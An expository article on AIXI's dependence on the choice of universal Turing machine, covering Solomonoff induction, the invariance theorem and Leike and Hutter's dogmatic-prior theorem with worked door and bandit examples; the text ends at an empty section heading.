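# AIXI's dependence on the choice of universal Turing machine

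## What is AIXI, and where does the universal Turing machine enter it?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. The agent starts out assuming only that some computer program could generate its surroundings, and it always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Marcus Hutter introduced the model in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) and developed it at length in his 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. He combined two older theories. Sequential decision theory determines how an agent should act if it knows the probabilities that govern the world. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, provides a way to assign those probabilities when they are unknown, giving more weight to explanations that can be expressed as shorter programs.

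A program's length depends on the computer that runs it, so Hutter had to base his definition of AIXI on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. There are infinitely many such machines, and in 2000 Hutter treated the choice among them as a detail. He and his doctoral student Jan Leike later proved, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), that an unlucky choice can make AIXI misbehave drastically.

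### Actions, percepts and value

At each time step t, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the example of a robot whose actions move its motors and send data over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its rewards might come from a human supervisor.

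The history is the full list of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the next action. Percepts up to step t cannot depend on actions taken after t, but environments are otherwise unrestricted. Most work on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards) assumes that the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. Hutter drops that assumption, so the same situation may never occur twice, and an environment may contain traps that no later action can escape.

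To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards. A discount function does this by giving each step t a weight γ_t, zero or positive, such that all the weights together have a finite sum. Write Γ_t for the sum of the weights from step t onward. The value of a policy π in an environment ν, judged at the start, is

V(π, ν) = the expected value of (γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …) / Γ₁

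where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards. The value at a later step t uses only the rewards from t onward, divides by Γ_t, and takes the expectation given the history. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does every value.

Suppose an agent can go through one of two doors, once. Behind the left door it receives a reward of 0.5 at every step. Behind the right door it receives nothing at the first step, then either 1 at every later step (with probability 0.6) or nothing forever (with probability 0.4). The most common discount function is geometric, with γ_t = γ^t for some constant γ below 1. The first step then has 1 − γ of the total weight, and all later steps together have γ. With γ = 0.9, the left door has value 0.5 and the right door has value 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the right door is better. With γ = 0.5, the value of the right door falls to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the left door is better.

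The discount function thus fixes how far ahead the agent looks. Under geometric discounting with γ = 0.9, 99 per cent of the weight falls within the next 44 steps; with γ = 0.5, it falls within the next 7. Setting every weight after some step m to zero gives the agent a finite lifetime and makes it indifferent to what happens afterwards. Every environment in Hutter's class has at least one optimal policy, meaning a policy that no other beats after any history, provided that the weights have a finite sum, the rewards are bounded, and there are only finitely many actions and percepts.

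### Program length as a weight

AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it has to spread its belief over all the candidates, with weights that depend on the universal Turing machine. If it knew the environment, it would only have to work out the optimal policy for it.

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite list of rules and an unlimited tape for memory. A universal Turing machine U can imitate every Turing machine. For each Turing machine T, there is a program p, a string of bits, that makes U produce the same output as T on any input. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million. Changing U can change these values, but the invariance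 theorem says that the change is at most a constant that doesn't depend on the object.

Treating a program's bits as the results of fair coin tosses turns complexity into a weight. The programs in this definition form a prefix-free set, which means that no program is the beginning of another. A sequence of tosses begins with a particular n-bit program with probability 2^(−n). This probability is the program's weight, so each extra bit halves it. No sequence can begin with two different programs from the set, so the weights add up to at most 1, as the weights of a prior must.

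The candidates are all the "lower semicomputable" environments, meaning those whose probabilities a program can approximate with estimates that only rise towards the true value. One can list these environments by listing the machines that generate them, and K(ν) is the complexity of ν's number in that list. The class contains every environment that a program can simulate. Leike argues that this probably includes the physical world, since current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable.

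### Two definitions of the universal mixture

The universal mixture, written ξ, is AIXI's model of the world. It combines all the environments into one. The more transparent of its two definitions is a weighted sum:

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(percepts | actions), summed over all environments ν

The vertical bar separates the percepts, which have probabilities, from the actions, which the agent supplies and which have none. Every environment in the class receives positive weight, and simple environments receive more than complex ones. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis that accompanies a software version of AIXI and its relatives, connects the first feature with Epicurus, who advised keeping every explanation that fits the facts, and the second with Ockham, who preferred simple explanations.

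The other definition never mentions a list of environments. It uses a monotone machine, which reads its input tape in one direction only and writes its output in one direction only, so that it can never take back what it has printed. If such a machine reaches a blank cell on the input tape it waits, as *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) explains in a recent restatement, and it may print more once more input arrives. Give a universal machine of this kind the agent's actions on one tape and random bits on another. Then ξ is the probability that its output begins with the percepts in question:

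ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the programs p with which U turns the actions into those percepts

Here |p| is the length of p, and the sum counts each program only up to the last bit that U needs to read. Each p gives a deterministic world, but the sum over these worlds still matches a sum over worlds that involve chance.

Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, give the argument for sequences of bits, without actions. Every program that makes their universal machine print anything consists of a code word that names some other machine T, followed by the bits that T reads. The program's length is the sum of the lengths of these two parts, so 2^(−program length) is a product of two factors, one for each part. Grouping the programs by code word then gives a weighted sum over machines, in which each machine T contributes its weight, 2^(−length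 of its code word), multiplied by the probability that T prints the sequence when it reads coin tosses. The first few random bits therefore pick out an environment, and the remaining bits provide the chance events inside it.

The coin-toss definition is therefore also a weighted sum over environments, but its weights come from the code words that U uses, which need not have length K(ν). One machine thus yields two mixtures with different exact values, though they differ by no more than a constant factor in either direction, as Hutter argued in 2000 for the version with actions. Wood and colleagues proved a stronger result about the two definitions taken over all machines. Except on the empty sequence, the priors that the coin-toss definition gives as U ranges over the universal monotone machines are exactly the weighted sums of environments whose weights are positive, add up to at most 1,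 and can be approximated from below by a program.

Constructing a machine from the weights starts with splitting each weight into powers of one half. A weight of 5/8 is 1/2 + 1/8, so the environment with that weight receives one code word of 1 bit and another of 3 bits. If the weights add up to no more than 1, a standard theorem on codes guarantees that there are enough code words, none of which is the beginning of another. A machine that reads a code word and then imitates the machine it names is universal, and its coin-toss prior has exactly the original weights.

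Leike and Hutter rely on this result for environments that respond to actions, where the actions enter only as an additional input. They describe the two definitions as equivalent but not necessarily equal. Choosing a universal machine for AIXI therefore means choosing a set of weights, and anyone who can write down a suitable set of weights has in effect chosen a universal machine. No further rule marks some of these machines as the proper ones.

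The environments in the class are called "semimeasures" because the probabilities of all the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. Some programs print a few percepts and stop, and others go on computing forever without printing anything more. No general procedure can pick these programs out in advance, so they stay in the sum, and some probability is lost at each step. The missing probability can be read as the chance that the environment ends, or that the agent dies. Leike and Hutter say that the choice of reading doesn't matter and that semimeasures are mainly a technical trick. The definition of value counts the missing part as zero reward. Rescaling ξ can turn it into a proper probability distribution, but then a program can no longer approximate it from below.

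### AIXI itself

AIXI is defined as a policy with the highest possible value in the environment ξ after every history. Shane Legg and Hutter later proposed a policy's value in ξ as a measure of intelligence.

With a finite lifetime m and equal weights on all its steps, AIXI considers every possible sequence of actions and percepts from now until step m. It multiplies the sum of each sequence's rewards by the sequence's weight, which is the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that reproduce the entire past and would also produce that future. Working backwards from step m, it alternately averages over what the environment might do and maximizes over its own possible actions, until it finds the best action for the present step.

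AIXI needs no separate mechanism for learning. Programs whose output contradicts the history drop out of the sum, and AIXI divides its belief among the rest in proportion to their original weights. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI's learning as the elimination of machines inconsistent with the history. If an environment is stochastic, an unlikely percept lowers its weight without eliminating it. The starting weights matter as long as several environments fit the history, and infinitely many fit any finite history.

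No computer can run AIXI. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes it as limit-computable, which would mean that some program could keep revising its guess at AIXI's next action and eventually settle on the right one, even if nobody could tell when it had settled. Four years later, Leike proved that AIXI is not limit-computable, although policies that come within any chosen margin of AIXI's value are. AIXI has always served more as a standard of comparison and a starting point for theory than as a design. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) extends it to agents that regard themselves as part of the world they predict. These agents also start from a prior that favours simple worlds.

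### What is left to choose

Once the class of environments and the weights of 2 to the minus program length are fixed, the only open choice in the prior is the machine U on which length is measured. Hutter wrote in 2000 that the model "(slightly) depends" on the universal machine, because program lengths are defined only up to an additive constant, but he still called the theory parameterless. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives the machine a larger role, calling it "crucially responsible" for AIXI's ability to deal with any computable environment. That is a reason to use some universal machine, but it doesn't help in choosing which one.

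Outside the prior there are a few more choices:

- The discount function, or the lifetime, decides how much the future counts, as with the two doors. Hutter considered this the only dependence that was not trivial.
- The sets of actions and percepts have to be finite. Hutter expected no bias from them as long as they are simple, for example all strings of a certain length.
- The range of the rewards is mostly a convention. Leike notes that one can stretch or shift the rewards without changing the optimal policies, provided that the environment's probabilities add up to 1. In a semimeasure a shift can matter, because missing probability counts as zero reward. If rewards ran from −1 to 0, an early end would be the best thing that could happen to the agent.
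- Two actions may have exactly the same value in ξ. AIXI may then take either, so that strictly speaking there can be several AIXIs for one machine.

The two-door example shows how the choice of machine can change the agent's action by changing the weights. Suppose that, instead of facing a known chance behind the right door, the agent doesn't know which of two environments it is in. For simplicity, these are the only candidates. In the generous environment the right door pays 1 at every step from the second onward, and in the barren one it never pays. The left door pays 0.5 per step in both. On one machine the generous environment has complexity 10 and the barren one 12, so the generous one has four times the weight, or 0.8 of the total. With γ = 0.9 the right door is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is more than the left door's 0.5, so the agent goes right. On another machine, with the world,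 rewards and discounting unchanged, the two complexities are swapped. The right door is then worth only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the agent goes left.

### Mixing priors, and the price in bits

How freely can one change the weights by changing the machine? The answer lies in a short lemma, which Leike and Hutter use to build their bad priors and which Leike repeats in his thesis. Take a universal mixture ξ whose weights a program can approximate from below, and any single environment ρ from the class. Take two fractions, q greater than 0 and q′ at least 0, with q + q′ no greater than 1. Then

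ξ′ = q · ξ + q′ · ρ

is again a universal mixture, and again an environment of the class.

We can prove this from the new weights. An environment other than ρ that had weight w in the old mixture now has weight q · w, and the weight of ρ changes from w_ρ to q · w_ρ + q′. The new weights are all positive, because the old ones were and q is greater than 0, and they add up to at most q + q′, which is at most 1. A program that approximates the old weights from below can approximate the new ones by multiplying them all by q and then adding q′ to the weight of ρ. The new weights therefore meet all the conditions for a universal prior, so ξ′ is a universal mixture, and a program can approximate it from below just as it can ξ.

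The lemma does not require ρ to be simple or plausible. Even an environment that had a prior weight of 2^(−1000) under the old machine can have nearly all of the weight under the new one.

This lowers the weight of every other environment from 2^(−K) to q · 2^(−K), the weight of a program log₂(1/q) bits longer. If the old mixture keeps a share q of one eighth, every environment in it looks 3 bits more complex than before, and ρ can have the remaining seven eighths. A machine with these weights reads the opening bits of its random tape. If they are 000, it runs the old machine on everything that follows, so every program of the old machine works on the new one with three zeros in front. If they are 1, 01 or 001, it runs ρ. These openings have a combined probability of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8.

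The new machine therefore needs three extra bits to run the old machine's programs. The old machine may need many more to run the new machine's programs, because it needs a description of ρ, which is long if ρ is complicated.

In the earlier example of the doors, the generous environment has a weight of 0.8 and the agent goes right. Mixing in the barren environment with q = 1/8 and q′ = 7/8 lowers the generous environment's weight to 0.1 and raises the barren one's to 0.9. The value of the right door falls from 0.72 to 0.09, so the agent goes left. The change of machine that produces this shift lengthens the programs for the generous environment by 3 bits.

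## Why does the choice of machine matter so little for prediction?

In 2000, Hutter called AIXI's dependence on the choice of machine slight, and he had grounds for saying so. AIXI takes its model of the world from Solomonoff's theory of induction, where changing the machine has a limited effect. A short argument bounds the effect on program lengths, and therefore on probabilities and wrong predictions. This argument no longer helps once the predictor has to act.

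### One interpreter for all programs

Stated exactly, the invariance theorem says that for any two universal machines U and U′ there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

K′(x) ≤ K(x) + c

where K measures length on U and K′ on U′. The proof needs only a program that makes U′ imitate U, and one exists because U′ is universal. Call it the interpreter and let c be its length. Take the shortest program p with which U prints x. If U′ receives the interpreter followed by p, it runs p just as U would and prints x. So U′ has a program for x of length |p| + c, and its shortest program cannot be longer than that. Exchanging the two machines gives the same inequality in the other direction, usually with a different constant. The proof uses nothing about x, which is why one constant serves for all strings.

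The two constants can differ greatly. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) imagines someone who tries to cheat by inventing a programming language in which the variable j stands for some long, patternless string. In that language, "print j" is a complete description of the string, but once a compiler turns the program into assembly code, that code contains the full string. Running the new language on the old machine therefore takes at least as many bits as the string contains, while running old programs in the new language may take only a few.

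### From lengths to probabilities

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of bits that it cannot influence. Write M(x) for the probability that it gives to x on machine U, which is the coin-toss definition of ξ with the actions left out. Having seen x, the predictor expects a 1 next with probability M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added at the end. Write M′ for the same thing on U′. Then for every x

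M′(x) ≥ 2^(−c) · M(x)

This property is called dominance. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* uses the interpreter again to prove it. For every program p that produces x on U, the interpreter gives U′ a program for x that is c bits longer and so has 2^(−c) times the weight. Adding up these weights gives the right-hand side. Other programs may also produce x on U′, but they can only increase the left-hand side.

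If translation adds 20 bits to each program, M′ gives every sequence at least about a millionth of the probability that M gives it. Even this small fraction is a useful guarantee because it doesn't shrink as the sequence gets longer.

To see this, score the predictions by log loss. A predictor that gave probability p to the bit that actually came next loses log₂(1/p) bits: 1 bit if p was a half, 2 bits if it was a quarter, almost nothing if it was close to 1. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its bits, each given the bits before it, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The total loss on x is therefore log₂(1/M(x)), and dominance becomes

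log₂(1/M′(x)) ≤ log₂(1/M(x)) + c

The predictor on U′ has a total loss at most c bits higher than the predictor on U, on any sequence of any length. If c is 20, the extra loss over a million predictions averages at most 0.00002 bits per prediction. Sterkenburg (2026) similarly shows in *Solomonoff induction* that the total loss of any weighted mixture of predictors exceeds that of a member with weight w by at most log₂(1/w). Both bounds hold regardless of where the sequence comes from.

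### Counting wrong predictions

Suppose a program generates the sequence deterministically, as with the binary digits of π, and the predictor always names the bit it considers more probable. Each time it names the wrong bit, it has given the right one a probability of at most a half, so M(x) falls by at least half at that step. After n mistakes, M(x) is at most 2^(−n). But M(x) can never fall below 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program for the sequence, because that program always contributes 2^(−K) to the sum. The predictor therefore makes at most K mistakes. Leike gives this argument in his thesis.

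If a sequence has complexity 100 bits on U, and running U's programs on U′ takes 20 extra bits, then the sequence has complexity at most 120 bits on U′. The predictor based on U makes at most 100 mistakes and the one based on U′ makes at most 120, however long the sequence is.

The bound requires the sequence to be computable. If each bit of a sequence is defined as the opposite of the predictor's prediction, every prediction fails. No program can generate that sequence, so it doesn't contradict the bound.

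For sources that involve chance even a perfectly informed predictor makes mistakes, so Leike counts the extra ones. Let P be the true source, K(P) its complexity, and E the expected number of mistakes up to some time by a predictor that knows P. The expected number of extra mistakes is then at most

K(P) · ln 4 + √(2 · E · K(P) · ln 16)

For a deterministic sequence, E is zero and only the first term remains, which is about 166 for a complexity of 120. This is looser than the limit of 120 because the general proof must hold for every kind of source and cannot use the halving argument.

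Leike adds that changing the machine changes this bound only by a constant. That is true for deterministic sequences, but for others the second term multiplies the complexity by E, which may grow without limit. If a source's likelier bit has probability 0.9 at every step, E is 1,000 after 10,000 steps, and the bound on extra mistakes is about 883 at complexity 100 and 982 at complexity 120. After a million steps, the gap between the two bounds grows from 99 to about 738.

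The problem is more with the bound than with the predictor. Another theorem in the thesis covers sources whose probabilities always differ from 1/2 by at least ε. Together with dominance, it limits the expected number of extra mistakes to K(P) · ln 2 / ε. In the example ε is 0.4, so the limits for the two machines are 173 and 208 after any number of steps, and changing the machine adds only a constant to this bound.

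Rathmanner and Hutter show that, on a deterministic sequence, the total probability that the predictor fails to assign to the correct next bit over all time is at most K · ln 2, or about 83 for a complexity of 120. Because this total is finite, the shortfall at each step must shrink towards zero, so the predictor becomes almost certain of the correct bit.

These results explain a practice that *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes in algorithmic information theory, the field that studies program length. Theorists in the field regard the choice of universal machine as largely insignificant and prove theorems that hold for every universal machine.

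### How bad a machine can be

The invariance theorem does not guarantee that c is small, and a badly chosen machine can cause c extra mistakes. Suppose the true sequence is an endless run of 1s and U′ works as follows. If the random tape begins with k 0s and then a 1, for any k from 0 to 19, U′ prints k 1s and then 0s forever. For example, a tape that begins with 001 makes it print two 1s and then 0s. If the tape begins with twenty 0s, U′ runs U on the rest.

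At the first step, half of the total probability belongs to the alternative that starts with 0. A few of U's programs in the other half also start with 0, so the predictor chooses 0 and is wrong. That alternative drops out. The second one now has at least half of the remaining probability, and it also predicts 0. This continues for 20 mistakes, each using up one of the 20 bits, until only U's own programs remain. The bound limits the number of mistakes but not how late the last one can come, because the alternatives could also match the true sequence for a million steps before departing from it.

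With 20 million alternatives there would be 20 million mistakes. Leike therefore accepts that no finite-time guarantee can be independent of the machine. Leike and Hutter point out that if the shortest program on some machine is longer than m bits, the bound does not even guarantee fewer than m mistakes. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy and Local Estimations* (2016), on estimating complexity in practice, similarly objects that the constant can be arbitrarily large and that the theorem gives no information about the rate of convergence.

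Even a small constant can distort predictions when there is little data. *LT^2C^2*, a 2013 paper on the complexity of short sequences, calls the choice of machine "a fundamental problem" for them, since any given sequence has minimal complexity on some machine. Suppose someone has seen ten 0s and wants the predictor to expect 1101 next. Let U′ be a machine that checks whether its program tape begins with ten 0s. If it does, U′ runs U on the rest of the tape. Otherwise, U′ prints ten 0s followed by 1101. After ten 0s, the predictor based on U′ gives 1101 a probability of at least 1023/1024, even though U′ needs only 10 extra bits to run any of U's programs. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) calls machines with such odd biases "gruesome".

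### Are only short sequences affected?

Rathmanner and Hutter argue that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences. They grant that, for any finite continuation of a short sequence, one can choose a machine that predicts it. But they argue that as the sequence gets longer, the prediction becomes independent of the machine. When the data is short, they suggest putting existing knowledge in front of it. If the predictor is first given all scientific knowledge, even a ten-bit experiment comes at the end of a very long sequence.

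This remedy is effective on an ordinary machine. The paper's example is a picture of about a million bits that repeats over and over. The bound on all mistakes is about a million, because the predictor has to learn the picture. After one complete copy, a very short program ("repeat what came before") can describe the rest, so a bound on future mistakes, which depends on complexity relative to the data already seen, becomes small.

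The answer holds against a rigged machine only if both machines are fixed before the data. The constant c is then fixed too, and a long enough sequence makes it negligible. If the data come first, the trick with 1101 works at any length. Even with all of science encoded in a trillion bits, U′ can be designed to print those bits followed by any chosen continuation, unless its tape begins with ten 0s. The continuation again has a probability of at least 1023/1024, and U's programs still need only 10 extra bits to run on U′. No finite amount of data is long enough to prevent this, so placing more knowledge in front doesn't help.

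Rathmanner and Hutter reply that nobody could build such a machine without knowing the data beforehand. They therefore assume that reasonable machines have short interpreters for one another. The rigged machine fails this test, because an interpreter for it on U would normally have to contain the trillion bits. The exception would be a string with a short description on U, but U's own predictor would already give that string substantial weight. If the interpreter in each direction is 20 bits long, the total losses of the two predictors never differ by more than 20 bits, so if one predicts a long sequence well, the other does nearly as well. This reply is sound for machines chosen without regard to the data, but it depends on an assumption about which machines are natural, and Rathmanner and Hutter concede that no rigorous definition of "natural" exists.

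Their claim that predictions become independent of the machine is also slightly too strong. Sterkenburg notes that for any two predictors of Solomonoff's type, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. This doesn't violate the bound on total loss, since one predictor can do better at some steps and worse at others forever, as long as neither gets more than a fixed number of bits ahead. But if the data come from any computable source, Leike's results imply that with probability 1 both predictors approach the true probabilities, and therefore each other. Even then, convergence can be slow, because on a computable sequence the remaining uncertainty about the next bit shrinks more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero.

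### Why the argument does not carry over to actions

Dominance itself survives the introduction of actions. The interpreter works just as well with the agent's actions on a second tape, so ξ′ gives every series of percepts at least 2^(−c) times the probability that ξ gives it, whatever the actions. Since rewards are never negative, the same factor applies to values:

V(π, ξ′) ≥ 2^(−c) · V(π, ξ)

For prediction, taking the logarithm turned this factor into a fixed number of bits, which becomes negligible when averaged over a long sequence. A policy's value is a single number between 0 and 1, so the factor applies in full. With c = 20, a policy with a value of 0.9 on one machine may have a value of less than a millionth on the other. In the earlier example, three bits were enough to send the agent through the left door, because the value of the right door fell to one eighth of what it had been,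 the lowest that dominance allows.

A predictor would soon have corrected the mistake. Suppose it only watches the right door and starts out 90 per cent sure that the door never gives a reward. If the door does give rewards, the first one disproves this belief, and the predictor is right from then on. It learns this whatever it predicted, because its predictions don't affect what it sees.

The agent that has gone left receives 0.5 at every step, as both environments imply, so its observations never distinguish them and its weights stay at 0.9 and 0.1 forever. Its predictions are always correct. Leike and Hutter describe the general pattern, in which AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions correctly, but generally not the value of actions it doesn't take. The halving argument applies only when a wrong belief produces a wrong prediction, which a belief about the other door never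 does.

An invariance theorem for AIXI would therefore have to concern rewards. One possible version is that for any two universal machines there is a constant c such that, in every environment and for every lifetime, AIXI on one machine collects at most c less total reward than AIXI on the other. In the example, suppose the generous environment is the true one and all steps up to a lifetime m count equally. AIXI on the old machine goes right and collects m − 1, while on the new machine it goes left and collects m/2. The shortfall is 499 for a lifetime of a thousand steps and 499,999 for a million, although translating between the machines takes 3 bits in both cases. A weaker theorem might require only that the average rewards per step draw closer over time, but here they stay near 1 and 0.5.

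This is a toy case with two candidate environments and a single choice, but Leike and Hutter showed that the problem remains with the full class of environments. They used a dogmatic prior, which makes the agent expect zero reward forever if it ever departs from one chosen policy. They concluded that "there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI".

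## How can a choice of machine make AIXI follow almost any policy?

In the example of the two doors, the agent missed the better reward because its prior gave too much weight to a barren environment behind one of them. The dogmatic prior does the same for every action the agent will ever take, so AIXI expects zero reward forever if it departs from a chosen policy. That policy may be as pointless as always pressing the same button. Leike and Hutter call the endless zero reward "hell", and they named the prior "dogmatic" because fear of hell makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology. Ten years later, Meulemans and colleagues cited it as a notable example of a universal prior with which AIXI fails to converge to optimal behaviour.

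### The theorem

Let π be any computable deterministic policy, meaning one that a program can carry out without tossing coins. Let ξ be any universal mixture and ε any number greater than 0. Write V(π, ξ | h) for the value of π in ξ from the history h onward, and call h consistent with π if every action in it is the one that π prescribes. Then there is another universal mixture ξ′ such that

after every history h that is consistent with π and has V(π, ξ | h) > ε, the action π(h) is the only optimal action in ξ′

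With ξ′ as its mixture, AIXI must follow π. The tie-breaking rule makes no difference, because no other action ties with π(h).

The condition V(π, ξ | h) > ε means that, after history h, the expected value of continuing to follow π is more than ε under the original mixture ξ. The true environment affects this estimate only through the percepts in h. A smaller ε makes the condition easier to meet. Since no value exceeds 1, the condition can be met only if ε is below 1.

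### An environment that punishes departures

The proof needs an environment ρ that copies the original mixture for as long as the agent obeys:

- If all the actions so far agree with π, ρ gives the percepts the same probability as ξ does.
- If the agent first departed from π at step k, ρ gives the percepts before step k the same probability as ξ does. From step k onward it returns one fixed percept with reward 0, with certainty.

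The zeros start with the percept that answers the forbidden action, so even the first departure earns nothing.

A program that approximates ξ from below can also approximate ρ, as long as it can check each action against π. This is why π has to be computable. So ρ belongs to AIXI's class of environments, and by the mixing lemma

ξ′ = ε · ξ + (1 − ε) · ρ

is a universal mixture. (The lemma requires fractions, so if ε is not one, a slightly smaller fraction takes its place.)

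These are the weights in Leike's thesis. The 2015 paper uses ε/2 and 1/2, which leaves some of the total weight unassigned but hardly changes the argument. The thesis also builds ρ differently, by giving each environment ν a copy that behaves like ν until the agent departs from π and returns zeros from then on. The new prior keeps a share ε of each old weight and moves the other 1 − ε to the copy, so the total stays the same. Averaging the copies using the old weights gives the ρ described above.

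Leike built ρ this way so that the proof would cover any class of environments that contains the twins, even if the class does not contain its own mixture. The problem therefore also affects other Bayesian agents (which average over candidate environments and update the weights by Bayes' rule), if their candidates include such inescapable punishments and the designer is free to choose the weights.

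### The proof, line by line

Suppose AIXI has followed π so far, with history h, and V(π, ξ | h) > ε. Let α be the action that π prescribes next and β any other action. Let ξ(h) be the probability that ξ assigns to the percepts in h, given the actions in h, with ρ(h) and ξ′(h) defined likewise.

1. The history contains no departure, so ρ(h) = ξ(h). It follows that ξ′(h) = ε · ξ(h) + (1 − ε) · ξ(h) = ξ(h).
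2. By Bayes' rule, the present weight of ρ within ξ′ is (1 − ε) · ρ(h) / ξ′(h), which equals 1 − ε. The present weight of ξ is ε. Both are the same as at the start.
3. A value is an expectation, so the value of any plan in ξ′ is the average of its values in ξ and ρ, with these weights: ε times its value in ξ plus 1 − ε times its value in ρ.
4. Consider the plan of taking α and obeying π forever. Along this path ρ and ξ are identical, so the plan has the same value in both, namely V(π, ξ | h). Its value in ξ′ is therefore also V(π, ξ | h), which is greater than ε. The best plan that starts with α is worth at least as much.
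5. Now consider any plan that starts with β. In ρ it is worth 0, whatever the agent does afterwards. In ξ it is worth at most 1, because no value exceeds 1. In ξ′ it is therefore worth at most ε · 1 + (1 − ε) · 0 = ε.

Taking α is worth more than ε and taking β is worth at most ε, so α is the only optimal action. AIXI takes α and receives a percept. The same comparison then applies to the longer history, provided that V(π, ξ | h) is still above ε.

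The proof makes no assumption about how good β really is. Line 5 already allows for the possibility that, under ξ, β leads to a reward of 1 at every future step. The agent's reasoning is also sound, because anyone who believed with probability 1 − ε that departing from the policy would forfeit all future reward would be right to keep following it. Leike and Hutter point out that, given its prior, AIXI optimally balances exploration against the use of what it knows. They write that the amount of exploration "varies wildly" with the prior, and the dogmatic prior can reduce it to none.

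### Why obedience never weakens the belief in punishment

As with the two doors, what the agent sees can't shift its weights, because both hypotheses predict it equally well. Let ε be 1/8, so that AIXI starts with a weight of 0.125 on ξ and 0.875 on ρ. Suppose it takes the prescribed action and receives a percept that had probability 0.6 under ξ. Since ρ copies ξ, the percept had the same probability under ρ. The weights become 0.125 × 0.6 = 0.075 and 0.875 × 0.6 = 0.525, and dividing both by their sum, 0.6, returns them to 0.125 and 0.875. The same happens after every percept, so AIXI's belief in punishment is still 0.875 after a million steps of obedience.

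The agent still learns other things in the meantime. Inside ξ, environments that predicted the percepts well gain weight relative to those that predicted them badly. AIXI may end up with an excellent model of its surroundings, but each environment keeps the same weight relative to its punished twin.

Watching another agent take the forbidden action every day and collect large rewards would not weaken AIXI's expectation of being punished for taking it. AIXI would learn to predict the other agent's success, but ρ copies ξ's predictions of everything an obedient agent sees, including that success, and adds punishment only when AIXI itself departs from the policy. These observations are therefore just as probable under ρ as under ξ.

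For the same reason, nobody could detect the dogma by testing the agent's predictions while it obeys. Line 1 of the proof shows that ξ′(h) = ξ(h) for every history h in which the agent has obeyed, so predictors based on the two mixtures would have the same log loss on those histories.

If the agent departs from the policy, ρ assigns probability 1 to one particular percept with zero reward, so any other percept would reduce ρ's weight to zero. The agent could therefore disprove its belief in ρ with a single departure, but that belief makes the expected reward of departing too low for the agent to try.

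### A machine that produces the prior

Let U be the original universal machine. For ε = 1/8, the new machine U′ begins by reading three bits from its random tape.

If the bits are 000, U′ runs U on the rest of the tape and outputs U's percepts, whatever the agent does. For the other seven combinations, U′ also runs a program for π and compares the agent's actions with π's. As long as they match, U′ outputs U's percepts. After the first mismatch, it outputs the percept with zero reward forever.

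The old programs again work with 000 in front, so U′ is universal. Each program p for U now appears in eight versions, all of them three bits longer than p and so with one eighth of its old weight. One version is the original world and seven are its punished twin. Adding up the weights of all programs gives

ξ′ = 1/8 · ξ + 7/8 · ρ

which is the dogmatic prior for ε = 1/8. Using n opening bits instead of three gives ε = 2^(−n), so each further bit halves the amount of expected reward that is enough to keep the agent obedient. With ten bits the threshold is below a thousandth.

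On the old machine, the punished worlds are usually less probable, as one would expect from a preference for simplicity. A program for a punished twin has to describe the policy and the punishment as well as the world. If this takes 20 more bits, the twin has about a millionth of the original's weight. On U′, the machine itself supplies the policy and the punishment for every program that doesn't begin with 000, and the twin has at least seven times the original's weight. This reversal takes only three extra bits, which is a small difference by the standards of the invariance theorem.

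### A bandit with two arms

A multi-armed bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, is the simplest kind of reinforcement learning problem. The agent repeatedly chooses which of several arms to pull and observes nothing but the reward, which depends only on the arm it just pulled. Its actions have no lasting consequences, so it loses very little reward by trying an unknown arm once.

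Let the left arm pay 0.3 at every pull and the right arm 0.9. The policy π is "always pull the left arm", and AIXI runs on the three-bit machine. Suppose it has pulled the left arm many times, and the original mixture's estimate for continuing has settled close to 0.3. For the right arm, AIXI calculates at most

1/8 · 1 + 7/8 · 0 = 0.125

If ξ assigned the right arm its true value of 0.9, the figure would be 0.1125. Either way 0.3 is larger, so AIXI pulls the left arm again, and the next calculation gives the same result. After a thousand pulls it has collected 300, whereas the right arm would have given 900. One pull of the right arm would have yielded 0.9 and refuted ρ.

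Before the first pull, AIXI doesn't know that the left arm pays 0.3. The theorem's condition then concerns V(π, ξ) with an empty history, which is the mixture's estimate of the value of always pulling left, averaged over every environment in the class. This estimate depends on U, not on the actual bandit. With ε = 1/8, AIXI pulls left if the estimate is 0.4. If it is 0.1, the theorem gives no guarantee, and AIXI may pull the right arm first, receive 0.9 and never expect the punishment again.

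The estimate could also dip below 0.125 during the first few pulls, while ξ is still learning. Leike's thesis shows that while the agent follows a policy, the policy's estimated value converges to its true value with probability 1. Here the true value is 0.3, so the estimate eventually stays above 0.125. AIXI thus keeps following the policy because it learns the value of its own actions correctly. A designer can make an early dip below the threshold less likely by using a few more opening bits to lower the threshold.

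### Imitating a policy in every environment

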